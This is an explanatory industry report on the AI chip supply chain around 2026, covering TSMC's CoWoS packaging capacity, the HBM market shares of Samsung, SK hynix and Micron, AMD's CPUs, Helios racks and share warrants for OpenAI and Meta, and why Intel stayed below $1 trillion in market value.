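TSMC's method for mounting an accelerator and its HBM on an interposer is called chip on wafer on substrate, or CoWoS. The main steps are:

1. TSMC makes the accelerator chips, tests them and cuts the good ones from their wafer. The memory company delivers finished HBM stacks.
2. On another wafer, TSMC makes the interposers, which contain very fine wiring. Some versions use a base of resin with small silicon bridges where the wiring has to be finest.
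3. Machines place the accelerator chips and HBM stacks on the interposers. Tiny metal bumps make the electrical connections.
4. TSMC fills the gaps with resin and thins the wafer from below until the vertical connections through it are exposed.
5. It cuts the wafer into separate modules and attaches each one to a substrate, a small board whose wiring spreads out until it is coarse enough for the server's circuit board. Then it tests the finished part.

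A bad joint in the third step can ruin an accelerator and all the memory around it, so customers will not trust a new packaging line with expensive parts until its yield is high. Few products needed CoWoS before 2023, so TSMC had built little capacity for it. When orders for AI accelerators jumped, TSMC could not package them on its ordinary lines instead.

### Packaging capacity in 2025 and 2026

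TSMC does not publish its CoWoS packaging capacity. In late 2025, analysts estimated it at about 75,000 to 80,000 wafers a month at the end of that year and 115,000 to 130,000 at the end of 2026. The company said packaging made up slightly over 10% of its revenue in 2025 and that it expected a low-teens percentage in 2026 (StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). With total revenue growing by 44%, packaging sales would rise from a little over $12 billion to about $20 billion or more.

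The number of accelerators grows more slowly than the number of wafers because packages are getting bigger. Engineers measure package size in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, 26 by 33 millimetres. TSMC now mass-produces five-reticle packages and is developing nine- and 14-reticle versions, according to Wallstreetcn. The table shows how many square interposers fit on a round 300-millimetre wafer, assuming none is faulty.

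| Size of interposer | Area | Number per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles, roughly that of Nvidia's Blackwell | 2,830 square millimetres | 17 |
| 5 reticles | 4,290 square millimetres | 12 |
| 9 reticles | 7,720 square millimetres | 5 |
| 14 reticles | 12,010 square millimetres | 3 |

75,000 wafers would hold about 1.28 million interposers at 17 per wafer, and 120,000 wafers would hold 1.44 million at 12 per wafer. So if every customer moved from the smaller size to five reticles, 60% more wafers would yield only 13% more packages, although each would contain more computing power and memory. Large squares also waste much of a round wafer. TSMC is working on a method called CoPoS that uses rectangular panels instead. A square panel 300 millimetres on a side would hold nine of the nine-reticle interposers, compared with five on a round wafer.

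Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's competing method, since customers who have their chips packaged elsewhere may still buy the wafers from TSMC. Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that outside packaging companies were also expanding.

More packaging capacity would not end the shortage by itself. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's two most advanced processes, which it calls 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre, were also short of capacity in September. Supply-chain sources told Chen that Nvidia and Apple were still the dominant customers for TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging, and that Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, had obtained more 3-nanometre capacity.

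TSMC can quickly reassign capacity that one customer gives up. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS capacity to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall. Nvidia could still receive more wafers than in 2026 because total capacity is growing. In October, Wei could not say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers were raising their orders while TSMC was adding capacity.

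### Samsung's mix of memory, manufacturing and phones

Samsung Electronics, based in Suwon, South Korea, is the least specialised company on the list. It makes memory chips, runs a foundry and sells phones, televisions and household appliances. In the last quarter of 2025, the chip division brought in a little under half of the company's revenue but about four-fifths of its operating profit. Memory prices have risen a lot since then, so the division's share of profit has probably grown.

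High memory prices also hurt the rest of Samsung. At Counterpoint's average price for the third quarter of 2026, the 12 gigabytes of DRAM in a good phone would cost about $180, up from about $40 a year earlier. The group gains nothing from the higher price when its phone business buys memory from its chip business, but it does gain on sales to others, including data centre owners. Samsung's shares cover the whole group, so investors cannot buy the AI business without the phone and washing machine businesses.

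Samsung's foundry business has been its weak point. TrendForce estimated its share of world foundry revenue at about 7% in the third quarter of 2025, against 71% for TSMC. Samsung moved to a new type of transistor in 2022, three years before TSMC, but had trouble making enough working chips and won few large customers. In 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla, and a chip partnership with OpenAI, disclosed in September 2026, may bring more work.

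Samsung could use its memory profits to catch up. When an analyst raised this in July, Wei replied that money was welcome but technology, manufacturing and customers' trust mattered more, and that changing foundries was not like buying milk from another shop. Wei has an interest in saying so, but Samsung's experience since 2022 supports him.

### How Samsung fell behind in HBM and recovered

Samsung led in the second generation of HBM. According to later Korean press reports, it cut back its HBM team in 2019 because it expected the market to stay small. Samsung also kept bonding its stacks with film, the method analyst Ray Wang considered inferior. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Samsung's HBM had failed Nvidia's tests because of heat and power use, a claim Samsung disputed. That October, the head of its chip business publicly apologised for the company's performance. Samsung's 12-layer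 HBM3E reportedly passed Nvidia's tests only in September 2025, when Nvidia was already preparing for HBM4.

Samsung took a larger technical risk with HBM4 than its rivals did. It built the stack from a newer generation of DRAM than SK hynix or Micron used, and its own foundry made the base chip on an advanced process. Samsung began commercial shipments in February 2026 and reported a speed of 11.7 gigabits a second per connection, above the about 10.7 that Nvidia's Rubin GPU needs.

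These are the three companies' HBM shares, according to Counterpoint. Micron's figures for 2026 are what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Quarter | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025, by shipments | 62% | 17% | 21% |
| January to March 2026, by revenue | 58% | 21% | About 21% |
| April to June 2026, by revenue | 50% | 33% | About 17% |

Samsung thus went from last place to a clear second in a year, and Bernstein thinks it took the lead in a later quarter. SK hynix's problems with HBM4 helped Samsung, and they may not last. But Samsung has shown that it can meet Nvidia's requirements, and it has more DRAM factory capacity than either rival.

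### How Micron reached $1 trillion with the smallest HBM business

Micron, based in Boise, Idaho, came late to HBM. It had promoted a competing kind of stacked memory, the Hybrid Memory Cube, until 2018. It later skipped a generation to make HBM3E, which Nvidia used in the H200 from 2024. UBS's 2027 forecasts for Samsung's and SK hynix's shares of the HBM market would leave about 20% for Micron.

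Its market value rests mostly on other memory. 박 (2026), in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, reported these results for the last quarter of Micron's financial year:

| June to August | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.3 billion | $54.2 billion |
| Operating costs | $7.7 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Operating profit | $3.7 billion | $43.8 billion |
| Operating margin | 32% | 81% |

Micron's revenue grew almost fivefold, while its costs rose by little more than a third. Rising memory prices brought its gross margin to 87%, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Its quarterly revenue was larger than TSMC's, although TSMC makes the processors in nearly every AI server.

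If Micron still had 17% of the HBM market in the third quarter, Bernstein's figures for Samsung and SK hynix imply that it sold about $3.3 billion of HBM, or 6% of its revenue. A year earlier, HBM had brought in nearly $2 billion, or close to 18%. The estimate combines figures from different firms and slightly different months, but Micron's HBM revenue could not have exceeded that of its cloud memory unit, which includes HBM and brought in $16.3 billion, or 30% of the total.

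That unit grew 3.6-fold in a year. Micron's core data-centre unit, which sells ordinary server memory and storage, grew more than 11-fold to $18.0 billion, with an operating margin of 85%. Phones, personal computers, cars and other devices provided most of the remaining revenue. Micron's small share of HBM may even have helped in 2026, because it left more factory capacity for ordinary DRAM when prices rose fastest.

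Ansari and Garg (2026), in *Micron postQ*, gave HBM more credit for the record in the previous quarter, which ended in May. They listed its rapid adoption alongside higher prices and costs that grew more slowly than sales. HBM also helped indirectly by making ordinary memory scarcer. The cloud unit's revenue had already quadrupled that quarter to $13.8 billion, and the company's capital spending was $7.1 billion (Micron, 2026). That spending was about 17% of company revenue, half of TSMC's proportion, which left a much larger share for shareholders.

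Micron forecast revenue of $60–63 billion for the quarter to November 2026, with a slightly lower gross margin. It has contracts for most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices, and it expects those prices to narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM. It also expects memory supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028. If Micron is right, HBM will contribute more to its profits than it did on the way to $1 trillion.

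### What one rack pays for

One of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks contains 72 GPUs made by TSMC and 576 stacks of HBM4 from the memory companies. Its 36 CPUs also have 54 terabytes of ordinary DRAM. At Counterpoint's average price, that DRAM would cost about $820,000, up from about $180,000 a year earlier, though Nvidia's contract prices may differ. Buyers of TPU or AMD GPU racks would also be paying most of the same suppliers.

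Adding up the seven companies' revenues counts some money twice. For example, Nvidia's direct costs of about $29 billion in the October quarter included payments that TSMC and the memory makers recorded as sales. The companies' profits do not overlap this way, because each company subtracts what it pays the others. Most of the value on the list comes from designing or making parts of the same machine, so when a customer cancels a rack, several of these companies lose an order.

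## AMD: server processors and a second source of AI GPUs

AMD reached $1 trillion with the smallest revenue of the seven companies. Its revenue was $13.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, less than an eighth of Nvidia's in the quarter to October. AMD is based in Santa Clara, California, and its main products for AI data centres are EPYC server CPUs and Instinct GPUs. Demand for the CPUs has grown because AI agents use them heavily. The GPUs give large AI developers an alternative to Nvidia, and AMD has offered two of these developers nearly a tenth of its shares each in return for large GPU orders.

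### What an AI agent does on a CPU

An AI agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its answers. Suppose a programmer asks one to find out why an online shop charges the wrong sales tax, and to fix it:

1. The agent's program, which runs on a CPU, sends the request to the model. The model runs on accelerators and answers with a command to search the shop's code for the word "tax".
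2. A CPU starts a sandbox, an isolated copy of the shop's software where mistakes do no damage. It runs the search there and returns the matching files.
3. The model reads the files and asks for the current tax rates. A CPU fetches a government web page and extracts the text.
4. The model writes a correction. A CPU rebuilds the software and runs a few hundred tests.
5. Two tests fail. The agent sends the error messages to the model, which tries again, and the cycle continues until every test passes.

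A chatbot's answer usually takes one model call and very little CPU time. An agent may make dozens of calls, with CPU work after each. If many agents are running at once, the number of CPU cores they need (a core is a unit that can run a program by itself) is roughly:

cores = agents using the model × (tool time ÷ model time) × cores per agent

Faster accelerators can increase the demand for CPUs. In a hypothetical example, accelerators generate responses for 1,000 agents at any moment. Each model call takes 10 seconds, and the search or test that follows takes 20 seconds on four cores. Another 2,000 agents are then using tools at any moment, and they need 8,000 cores, or about 31 of AMD's largest CPUs. If faster accelerators cut the model call to 5 seconds and still serve 1,000 agents at a time, the tools need 16,000 cores. Actual deployments often need more cores, because many operators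 keep a sandbox reserved while the model is working.

On the November results call, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called agents the "next killer app for CPUs in the cloud" (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). AMD's server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses each more than doubled in the third quarter, when the company had forecast growth of more than 80%. Su has a commercial interest in promoting CPUs, but Counterpoint's estimate that AI data centres now use more CPUs per GPU also supports her claim. Neither the sales nor the estimate isolates the effect of agents, and AMD has also been taking customers from Intel, which would have raised its sales anyway.

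The newest EPYC generation, Venice, has up to 256 cores and began generating revenue in the third quarter. AMD has also designed Helion, a rack with no GPUs that holds up to 144 Venice CPUs. Nvidia's competing CPU, Vera, has 88 cores. AMD claims that a rack of its largest CPUs can run about twice as many agents as a Vera rack with the same power supply. But AMD based this estimate on core and thread counts, so it is weak evidence of how quickly either rack would finish real work.

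EPYC CPUs also work with other companies' accelerators. OpenAI chose them as the host processors for its first custom accelerator, so AMD sells CPUs for use with a chip that Broadcom helped develop.

### The MI400 GPUs and the Helios rack

AMD launched the MI400 series in July 2026. The main AI chip is the MI455X, and another chip, the MI430X, is for scientific computing, which needs higher numerical precision. In its contracts, AMD calls this generation the MI450.

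AMD's earlier servers usually linked eight GPUs. Helios, its first rack-scale system, links 72 MI455X GPUs and includes 18 Venice CPUs, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). The other Helios figures below come from AMD and predate the launch.

| | AMD Helios | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 72 GPUs and 18 CPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |
| HBM per GPU | 432 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
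| HBM in the rack | 31.1 terabytes | 20.7 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 19.6 terabytes a second | 22 terabytes a second |
| Links between GPUs, whole rack | 260 terabytes a second | 260 terabytes a second |
| Peak 4-bit operations per GPU | 40 quadrillion a second | 50 quadrillion a second |
| Main software | ROCm | CUDA |

Helios has 50% more memory than Nvidia's rack but reads it about 11% more slowly. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would leave about 30 terabytes free on Helios and just under 20 on Nvidia's rack. Operators can use that space for the key-value caches of long conversations, so Helios could hold about 50% more of them. With the same number of conversations on each, Nvidia's rack should generate responses somewhat faster because it reads the weights and caches more quickly.

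AMD's MI455X gets its bandwidth from 12 stacks of HBM4, while Nvidia's Rubin GPU uses eight. Each AMD stack therefore has to deliver only about 1.63 terabytes a second, or 6.4 gigabits a second per connection. The industry standard is 8 gigabits a second per connection, and Nvidia needs about 10.7. AMD should find it easier to get memory that is fast enough, but a Helios rack needs 864 stacks, compared with 576 for Nvidia's, and HBM is scarce and expensive.

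AMD uses Ethernet-based links instead of Nvidia's NVLink, and its Helios rack is built to Meta's open specification, according to a company filing. Other manufacturers can therefore make compatible parts. HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro planned to ship Helios systems in the fourth quarter.

ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, has long been the weaker part of its AI offering. It is open source, so a large customer can fix and tune it without waiting for AMD. PyTorch and the most widely used programs for serving language models already run on the MI455X. OpenAI is tuning its own models for the chip with Triton, its language for writing GPU kernels.

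AMD is also counting on AI to write the software its GPUs lack. Anthropic and AMD are using Claude to tune programs for Instinct GPUs and speed up work on ROCm. If coding agents can do most of the rewriting of CUDA programs, even a small company might be able to afford to switch. But Nvidia's engineers can use the same agents, so AMD may close the software gap more slowly than it hopes.

### "Up to 30% more tokens per dollar"

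AMD advertises that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than the leading competitor. According to a footnote in the launch announcement, the figure is an estimate by AMD's own laboratory. It compares Helios with Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack on one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with long prompts and shorter answers. The costs are based on AMD's projection of each GPU's hourly rental price.

The claim therefore depends on price as well as speed. If the two racks produced the same number of tokens, Helios would have to rent for 23% less to be 30% better value. If Helios produced 10% fewer tokens, it would have to rent for 31% less. Nvidia could respond by cutting its prices. At its latest gross margin, a 23% cut would still leave it with a margin of about 68%. Rent also covers electricity and buildings, so Nvidia would have to cut hardware prices by more than 23% to match a 23% lower rent,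 but it has room to do so.

Another claim in the same announcement is a reason to read these numbers carefully. AMD says that its MI350P, a GPU for ordinary servers, produces up to 4.2 times as many tokens per dollar as the competition. The footnote names Nvidia's two-year-old H200 as the competitor but gives the price of a server with a different Nvidia GPU, the RTX PRO 6000. The 4.2 figure is also the best result from nine load levels.

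Su said in November that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks running and that performance was very strong. Independent tests of installed racks, at the prices customers pay, would be better evidence than either statement. The orders are some evidence that Helios works well enough to buy, but AMD gave two of the largest customers an unusual incentive to place them.

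### Agreements for up to 14 gigawatts

AMD has three gigawatt-scale agreements. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) gives the terms for OpenAI, and its *Form 8-K* (2026) gives those for Meta.

| Customer | Date | Maximum size | Binding order at signing | AMD shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 October 2025 | 6 gigawatts | First gigawatt | Up to 160 million, until 5 October 2030 |
| Meta | 23 February 2026 | 6 gigawatts over five years | First gigawatt | Up to 160 million, until 23 February 2031 |
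| Anthropic | 22 July 2026 | 2 gigawatts | AMD has announced only the maximum | None announced |

So OpenAI and Meta had committed to 2 of their combined 12 gigawatts when they signed. If a Helios rack draws about 200 kilowatts, within the range analysts expected for Nvidia's racks, a gigawatt would power about 5,000 racks, or 360,000 GPUs. The actual number would be lower because cooling and other equipment also use power.

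AMD has not published a total value for its Meta agreement, but Jean Hu, its chief financial officer, said on a conference call that each gigawatt would bring in double-digit billions of dollars (AMD, 2026). The agreement is usually valued at up to $60 billion over five years, or $10 billion per gigawatt, the lowest amount that fits Hu's description. *AMD：AI圈的“硅谷银行* (郑, 2026) put the possible value at more than $100 billion.

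Meta is getting its own version of the GPU. AMD builds its large processors from chiplets, small chips joined in one package, and can combine them differently for different customers. Engineers from both companies chose an arrangement to suit Meta's most common AI tasks. Hu said the custom version needed no additional tape-out, so Meta avoids much of the cost and delay of a fully custom chip. The GPU also remains programmable, so it could still be useful if Meta's models change.

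AMD expects customers to install roughly 3 gigawatts of its GPUs in 2027. At $10 billion or more per gigawatt, that would bring in at least $30 billion. Su said AMD knew which data centres the GPUs would go to and had planned the land and power with its customers.

### How the OpenAI warrant works

A warrant is a right to buy new shares from a company at a fixed price. OpenAI's covers 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total. AMD had 1.63 billion shares in January 2026, according to its annual report (AMD, 2026). The warrant shares equal 9.8% of that number, but issuing them would increase the total, so OpenAI would own 8.9% of the company. If Meta also received all its warrant shares, each would own about 8.2%.

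RTÉ reported that AMD was worth $267 billion when it announced the deal, or about $165 a share. The warrant has become much more valuable since then:

| AMD share price | When | Value of 160 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| About $165 | Before the announcement, October 2025 | $26 billion |
| $600 | Final price target | $96 billion |
| $615.52 | Close on 21 September 2026 | $98 billion |
| $489.19 | Close on 19 November 2026 | $78 billion |

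OpenAI receives the shares in instalments, and several conditions have to be met for each:

- **Purchases:** The first instalment vests, meaning that OpenAI earns it, after AMD delivers the first gigawatt of MI450 GPUs. OpenAI earns the full 160 million only if it or its partners buy 6 gigawatts.
- **Share price:** AMD's shares must reach a series of rising targets, of which the last is $600.
- **Technical and commercial conditions:** OpenAI must also meet these before it can exercise the right to buy shares it has earned.
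- **Time:** Anything OpenAI has not earned and unlocked by 5 October 2030 lapses. It also lapses if AMD ends the supply agreement because OpenAI has broken it.

AMD's close of $615.52 on 21 September was above the final and highest price target. One day at that price may not be enough, because the filing also mentions "stock performance thresholds" that its summary doesn't describe. ABI Research notes that AMD redacted the detailed price and technical milestones.

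OpenAI had almost certainly not earned any shares by then, whatever AMD's share price. AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume only in the third quarter, when its whole data-centre business had revenue of $8.5 billion. A gigawatt of GPUs costs more than that, even at the bottom of AMD's range, and several other customers were also receiving the MI455X.

When OpenAI does exercise the warrant, it needn't pay the cent per share in cash. It can give up a few shares instead, under this formula:

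shares received = shares exercised × (market price − $0.01) ÷ market price

At an average market price of $615.52, OpenAI would give up about 2,600 of its 160 million shares.

### Whether the warrants are worth their cost

AMD pays with new shares at the expense of its existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company. If OpenAI receives all its shares, the agreement must make AMD at least 9.8% more valuable than it would otherwise have been for existing shareholders to break even. With Meta's warrant included, the two agreements together must add at least 19.6%. Investors evidently thought the OpenAI agreement would add enough, because AMD's shares rose by almost a quarter on the day the companies announced it.

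Analysts were more critical of the Meta deal. Vivek Arya of Bank of America estimated on the February call that AMD was giving Meta about $30 billion of stock in exchange for $30–35 billion of net income, which he called an even swap. He asked why AMD had to give up a tenth of its equity if the product was so good. Su replied that the deal would add to earnings per share, and that working closely with Meta would improve AMD's software and future chips for every customer. If AMD's shares reached $600, Meta's stake would be worth $96 billion, about three times the profit Arya estimated, although AMD's other shareholders would also have gained a great deal by then.

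The price targets protect those shareholders less than they seem to, because AMD's shares can rise for reasons that have little to do with OpenAI. AI agents may increase demand for CPUs, or investors may favor chipmakers in general. If the shares reached the targets that way, OpenAI would only need to complete its purchases.

Timothy Arcuri of UBS asked whether other customers would now demand the same terms. Su said only a handful of companies bought on this scale. The agreement with Anthropic five months later supports her answer so far, since OpenAI and Meta are still the only customers to which AMD has promised shares. Anthropic also agreed to a smaller maximum.

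The warrants also affect AMD's reported sales. Under US accounting rules, a company that gives shares to a customer generally deducts their value on the day of the grant from the revenue it earns from that customer. AMD's accounts will therefore not show the full rise in what the shares are worth to OpenAI. Analysts raised the subject repeatedly on the November results call, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026).

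### Results for the second and third quarters of 2026

AMD reported its third-quarter results on 3 November. The second-quarter figures below are from AMD (2026), and later figures are from 凤凰网科技's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). The adjusted gross margin excludes share-based pay and the accounting cost of past acquisitions.

| | April to June | July to September | Forecast for October to December |
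|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.54 billion | $13.38 billion | About $17 billion |
| Growth in a year | 50% | 45% | About 66% |
| Data-centre revenue | $6.72 billion | $8.55 billion | – |
| PC and gaming revenue | $3.84 billion | $3.72 billion | – |
| Revenue from embedded chips | $0.98 billion | $1.11 billion | – |
| Data-centre operating profit | $2.10 billion | $2.88 billion | – |
| Operating profit of the whole company | $1.99 billion | $2.83 billion | – |
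| Adjusted gross margin | 56% | 56% | About 55% |

AMD's data-centre revenue rose 97% from a year earlier in the third quarter. Server CPU sales more than doubled, so the rest of the data-centre business, mostly Instinct GPUs, must have grown by less than 97%. AMD's CPU sales were therefore growing faster than its AI GPU sales in the quarter when it passed $1 trillion. That should change as customers install Helios.

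AMD kept 21% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, compared with 67% for Nvidia in the quarter to October. Part of the gap comes from AMD's lower gross margin, and the rest comes from its smaller size. AMD's operating expenses, which are mostly research, took up about a third of its revenue. Nvidia spent about twice as much, but that was 8% of its revenue.

For the fourth quarter, AMD expects $3.6 billion more revenue than in the third quarter and a gross margin one percentage point lower, which implies a margin of roughly 51% on the additional sales. The estimate is rough because AMD rounds its margins. The margin is probably lower because Helios includes a lot of expensive memory and other parts that AMD has to buy. But AMD expects adjusted operating expenses of $3.75 billion, so its adjusted operating profit would still rise from $3.9 billion to about $5.6 billion. Selling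 racks at a lower margin can make AMD more profitable as long as sales grow much faster than its research budget.

AMD also expects revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, with server CPU revenue doubling. If the fourth quarter meets the forecast, 2026 revenue will be about $52 billion, so 2027 revenue would be at least $94 billion. Third-quarter revenue beat AMD's August forecast of $13 billion. Adjusted earnings per share reached $2.09, according to *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026).

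AMD's PC and gaming businesses are weaker. Gaming revenue fell 40% in a year, and Su said higher memory prices had slowed PC sales late in the quarter. She is planning for the PC market to shrink by a double-digit percentage in 2027. The memory shortage that made SK hynix and Micron so profitable is therefore reducing AMD's PC sales, even as AMD earns more from data centres.

### Hunterbrook's allegations about China

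In November some investors regarded AMD as a safer choice than Nvidia, whose chief executive had just resigned. On 19 November Hunterbrook Media, an investigative publisher, argued that AMD was at least as exposed as Nvidia to the export rules for China. An affiliated fund, Hunterbrook Capital, had sold AMD's shares short, so it would profit if they fell.

The main allegation concerns IEIT Systems, a Chinese server maker that the US Commerce Department put on its Entity List in March 2025, which means suppliers need a licence to send it US-controlled technology. Hunterbrook found that IEIT had since published server updates with at least six newer versions of AMD's firmware, the code that starts a server's processor. The latest appeared on 19 October 2026. Three other server makers, Maginfra in China, Kaytus in Singapore and Aivres in California, offered firmware that was 99.94% identical,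 according to China Money Network's *AMD Shares Slide as China Firmware Allegations Put Lisa Su Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Hunterbrook did not establish how the firmware reached IEIT. AMD, a distributor or another technology company might have supplied it, possibly under a licence. According to Phillips (2026), in *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion and Kept Falling*, Hunterbrook said that its records do not on their own establish a violation of export law. AMD said that it complies with the export rules and that the report misrepresented its business practices and relationships.

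AMD billed customers in China and Hong Kong $7.75 billion in 2025, or 22.4% of its revenue, a larger share than Nvidia's 13% in the year to January 2025. AMD's figure covers all its products, including PC processors, so only part of it depends on licences for AI chips. In the second quarter of 2025, AMD took an $800 million charge, mainly for MI308 GPUs that new US export controls had stopped it from selling.

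The same day, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published a table of applications to export AI chips to China. Eight were from AMD, each for 75,000 of its older MI325X GPUs, according to Hunterbrook Media's *Congress Releases Confidential Files Detailing Requests by AMD and Nvidia* (2026). By 11 May 2026, the government had approved four of the applications, for customers that included subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, but none of those chips had shipped. In every application, AMD had told the Commerce Department that the risk of the chips going to someone else was low. The committee did not accuse AMD of wrongdoing.

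AMD's shares fell 7.7% on 19 November, cutting its market value by about $67 billion. The shares had been rising before the report appeared at 10:27 that morning, so the report probably caused much of the fall. But the whole market also turned down during the day, and small investors were selling AMD to buy shares in Anthropic, which began trading that day.

Hunterbrook also criticized AMD's financial support for its customers in a second report, which 金融界's *AMD股价重挫！做空机构Hunterbrook出手，质疑AI融资模式* (2026) attributes to The Bear Cave, Hunterbrook's investment newsletter. By the newsletter's count, AMD had provided $28 billion of credit support by guaranteeing partners' leases and promising to rent any cloud capacity they could not sell. AMD had also committed $48.8 billion to its suppliers. Hunterbrook compared AMD to Silicon Valley Bank, the California bank that failed in 2023, because AMD's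 growth comes from customers it helps to finance.

The comparison exaggerates the danger. A bank can fail within days if depositors withdraw their money, but AMD has no depositors, and in June it had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments against $3.2 billion of debt. It could also use or rent out some of the cloud capacity it had to take over. Still, $28 billion is more than twice its cash and investments. If AI developers cut their spending, AMD would have to pay on these promises while its GPU sales were falling. Broadcom runs the same risk with its guarantees.

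## Intel: why it stayed below $1 trillion

Intel's shares rose more than AMD's between January and September 2026, but the company was still worth less than two-thirds as much. TechSpot valued Intel at $643.5 billion on 21 September, after its shares had risen 208% that year. AMD's shares had risen 185%, according to the Reuters story on KSL. Intel's shares would have had to rise another 55% for the company to reach $1 trillion. Like AMD, Intel designs CPUs for personal computers and servers, but it makes most of them in its own factories.

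### A low starting point

Intel stayed below $1 trillion partly because it started 2026 worth much less than AMD. Its shares began the year at about $37, based on figures in *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High* (Moadel, 2026). With 4.99 billion shares, Intel was worth about $184 billion, while AMD was worth about $350 billion. If Intel had started at AMD's value, its 208% rise would have taken it to almost $1.1 trillion.

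| Date | Share price | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | About $37 | About $184 billion |
| 30 June 2026, record high | $142.35 | About $718 billion |
| 21 September 2026 | About $113 | $643.5 billion |
| 4 December 2026, midday | $59.70 | About $300–340 billion |

*Intel (NASDAQ:INTC) Trading Up 6%* (Hupp, 2026) gives the date of the record. The June value uses the 5.04 billion shares outstanding at the end of that month, while TechSpot's September figures imply about 5.7 billion. Intel sold $23 billion of new shares between July and October, and the higher count probably also includes shares it had yet to issue. Even with 5.7 billion shares, Intel would have been worth about $810 billion at its peak.

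### Server customers lost to AMD

Intel and AMD CPUs run the same set of instructions, called x86, so a customer can switch between them without rewriting its programs. In 2017 almost nobody did. That year AMD launched EPYC, and Intel has lost share of the server market every year since. These are approximate figures from Mercury Research, a firm that tracks CPU sales, except the revenue share for 2018, which is based on AMD's own account:

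| Period | Intel's share of x86 server CPUs, by units | By revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 99% | – |
| Late 2018 | 97% | 98% |
| Late 2019 | 95% | – |
| Late 2020 | 93% | – |
| Late 2021 | 89% | – |
| Late 2022 | 82% | – |
| Late 2023 | 77% | 68% |
| Late 2024 | 75% | 64% |
| Late 2025 | 71% | 59% |
| July to September 2026 | 64.5% | – |

The latest figure is calculated from AMD's 35.5% share, as reported in *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026). Intel's revenue share is lower than its unit share because AMD sells more of the expensive chips with many cores.

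Intel counts CPUs for network and storage equipment in data centres, but AMD does not. If both used the same method, AMD's share of units in the second quarter of 2026 would have been 46.4% instead of 34.5%, according to *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026). These figures exclude CPUs based on the rival Arm instruction set, such as Amazon's Graviton, Google's Axion and Nvidia's Vera, so Intel's share of all server CPUs is even lower.

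But Intel lost share throughout 2026 while its market value more than tripled. Demand grew fast enough for both companies. Server CPU shipments rose 20% in a year (Tom's Hardware, *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*) and reached 8.13 million in the third quarter (Peddie, 2026, *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined -3.4% sequentially and -6.5% year over year*).

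Intel had about 72% of the market a year earlier. If the market grew 20% while that share fell to 64.5%, Intel shipped only about 7% more server CPUs, while AMD shipped about 50% more. But Intel's data-centre revenue grew 78%. Some of that growth came from custom chips, but most must have come from higher prices and a shift to more expensive models. Intel therefore benefited more from the CPU shortage than from winning customers, and it would probably have to reverse some of its price increases if supply caught up.

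### Accelerators that Intel abandoned

Intel has tried for almost 20 years to sell a chip that could compete with Nvidia's GPUs.

| Product | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Larrabee, a graphics chip made of many small x86 cores | Intel cancelled the consumer version in 2009 |
| Xeon Phi, based on Larrabee and used in supercomputers | Launched in 2012; Intel began to withdraw it in 2018 |
| Nervana's AI chips | Intel bought the company in 2016 and dropped its chips in 2020 |
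| Gaudi, from Habana Labs | Intel bought Habana for about $2 billion in 2019; Gaudi missed a $500 million sales target in 2024 |
| Ponte Vecchio, a large data-centre GPU | Arrived years late for the Aurora supercomputer; Intel stopped offering it for new systems in 2024 |
| Falcon Shores, its planned successor | In January 2025 Intel decided to use it only for internal tests |
| GPU D-Series, formerly Crescent Island | Presented in 2025 for inference; still on the way in October 2026 |

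Intel kept replacing its accelerator lines before customers had much reason to adopt them. Developers who had tuned programs for Xeon Phi or Nervana had to start again on the next product, while programs written for CUDA in 2010 could usually still run on Nvidia's newer GPUs. Intel sold few of the last two generations of Gaudi even though TSMC, which also made its rivals' chips, manufactured them, so Intel's own factories were not the main reason for the weak sales.

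The GPU D-Series is a more modest attempt. Intel designed it with 160 gigabytes of the low-power memory found in phones instead of HBM, which is scarce. That memory is much slower than HBM, so the chip is unlikely to suit the largest models as well as Nvidia's or AMD's GPUs. In the meantime, Intel sells CPUs to go with other companies' accelerators, and has demonstrated racks that combine its Xeon server CPUs with chips from the start-up SambaNova.

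Intel's lack of an AI accelerator probably explains a large part of the gap between its market value and AMD's. AMD's agreements imply at least $30 billion of AI GPU sales in 2027, while Intel's whole data-centre business had annualised sales of about $29 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Still, a chipmaker can reach $1 trillion without an accelerator, as Micron and SK hynix did by selling memory.

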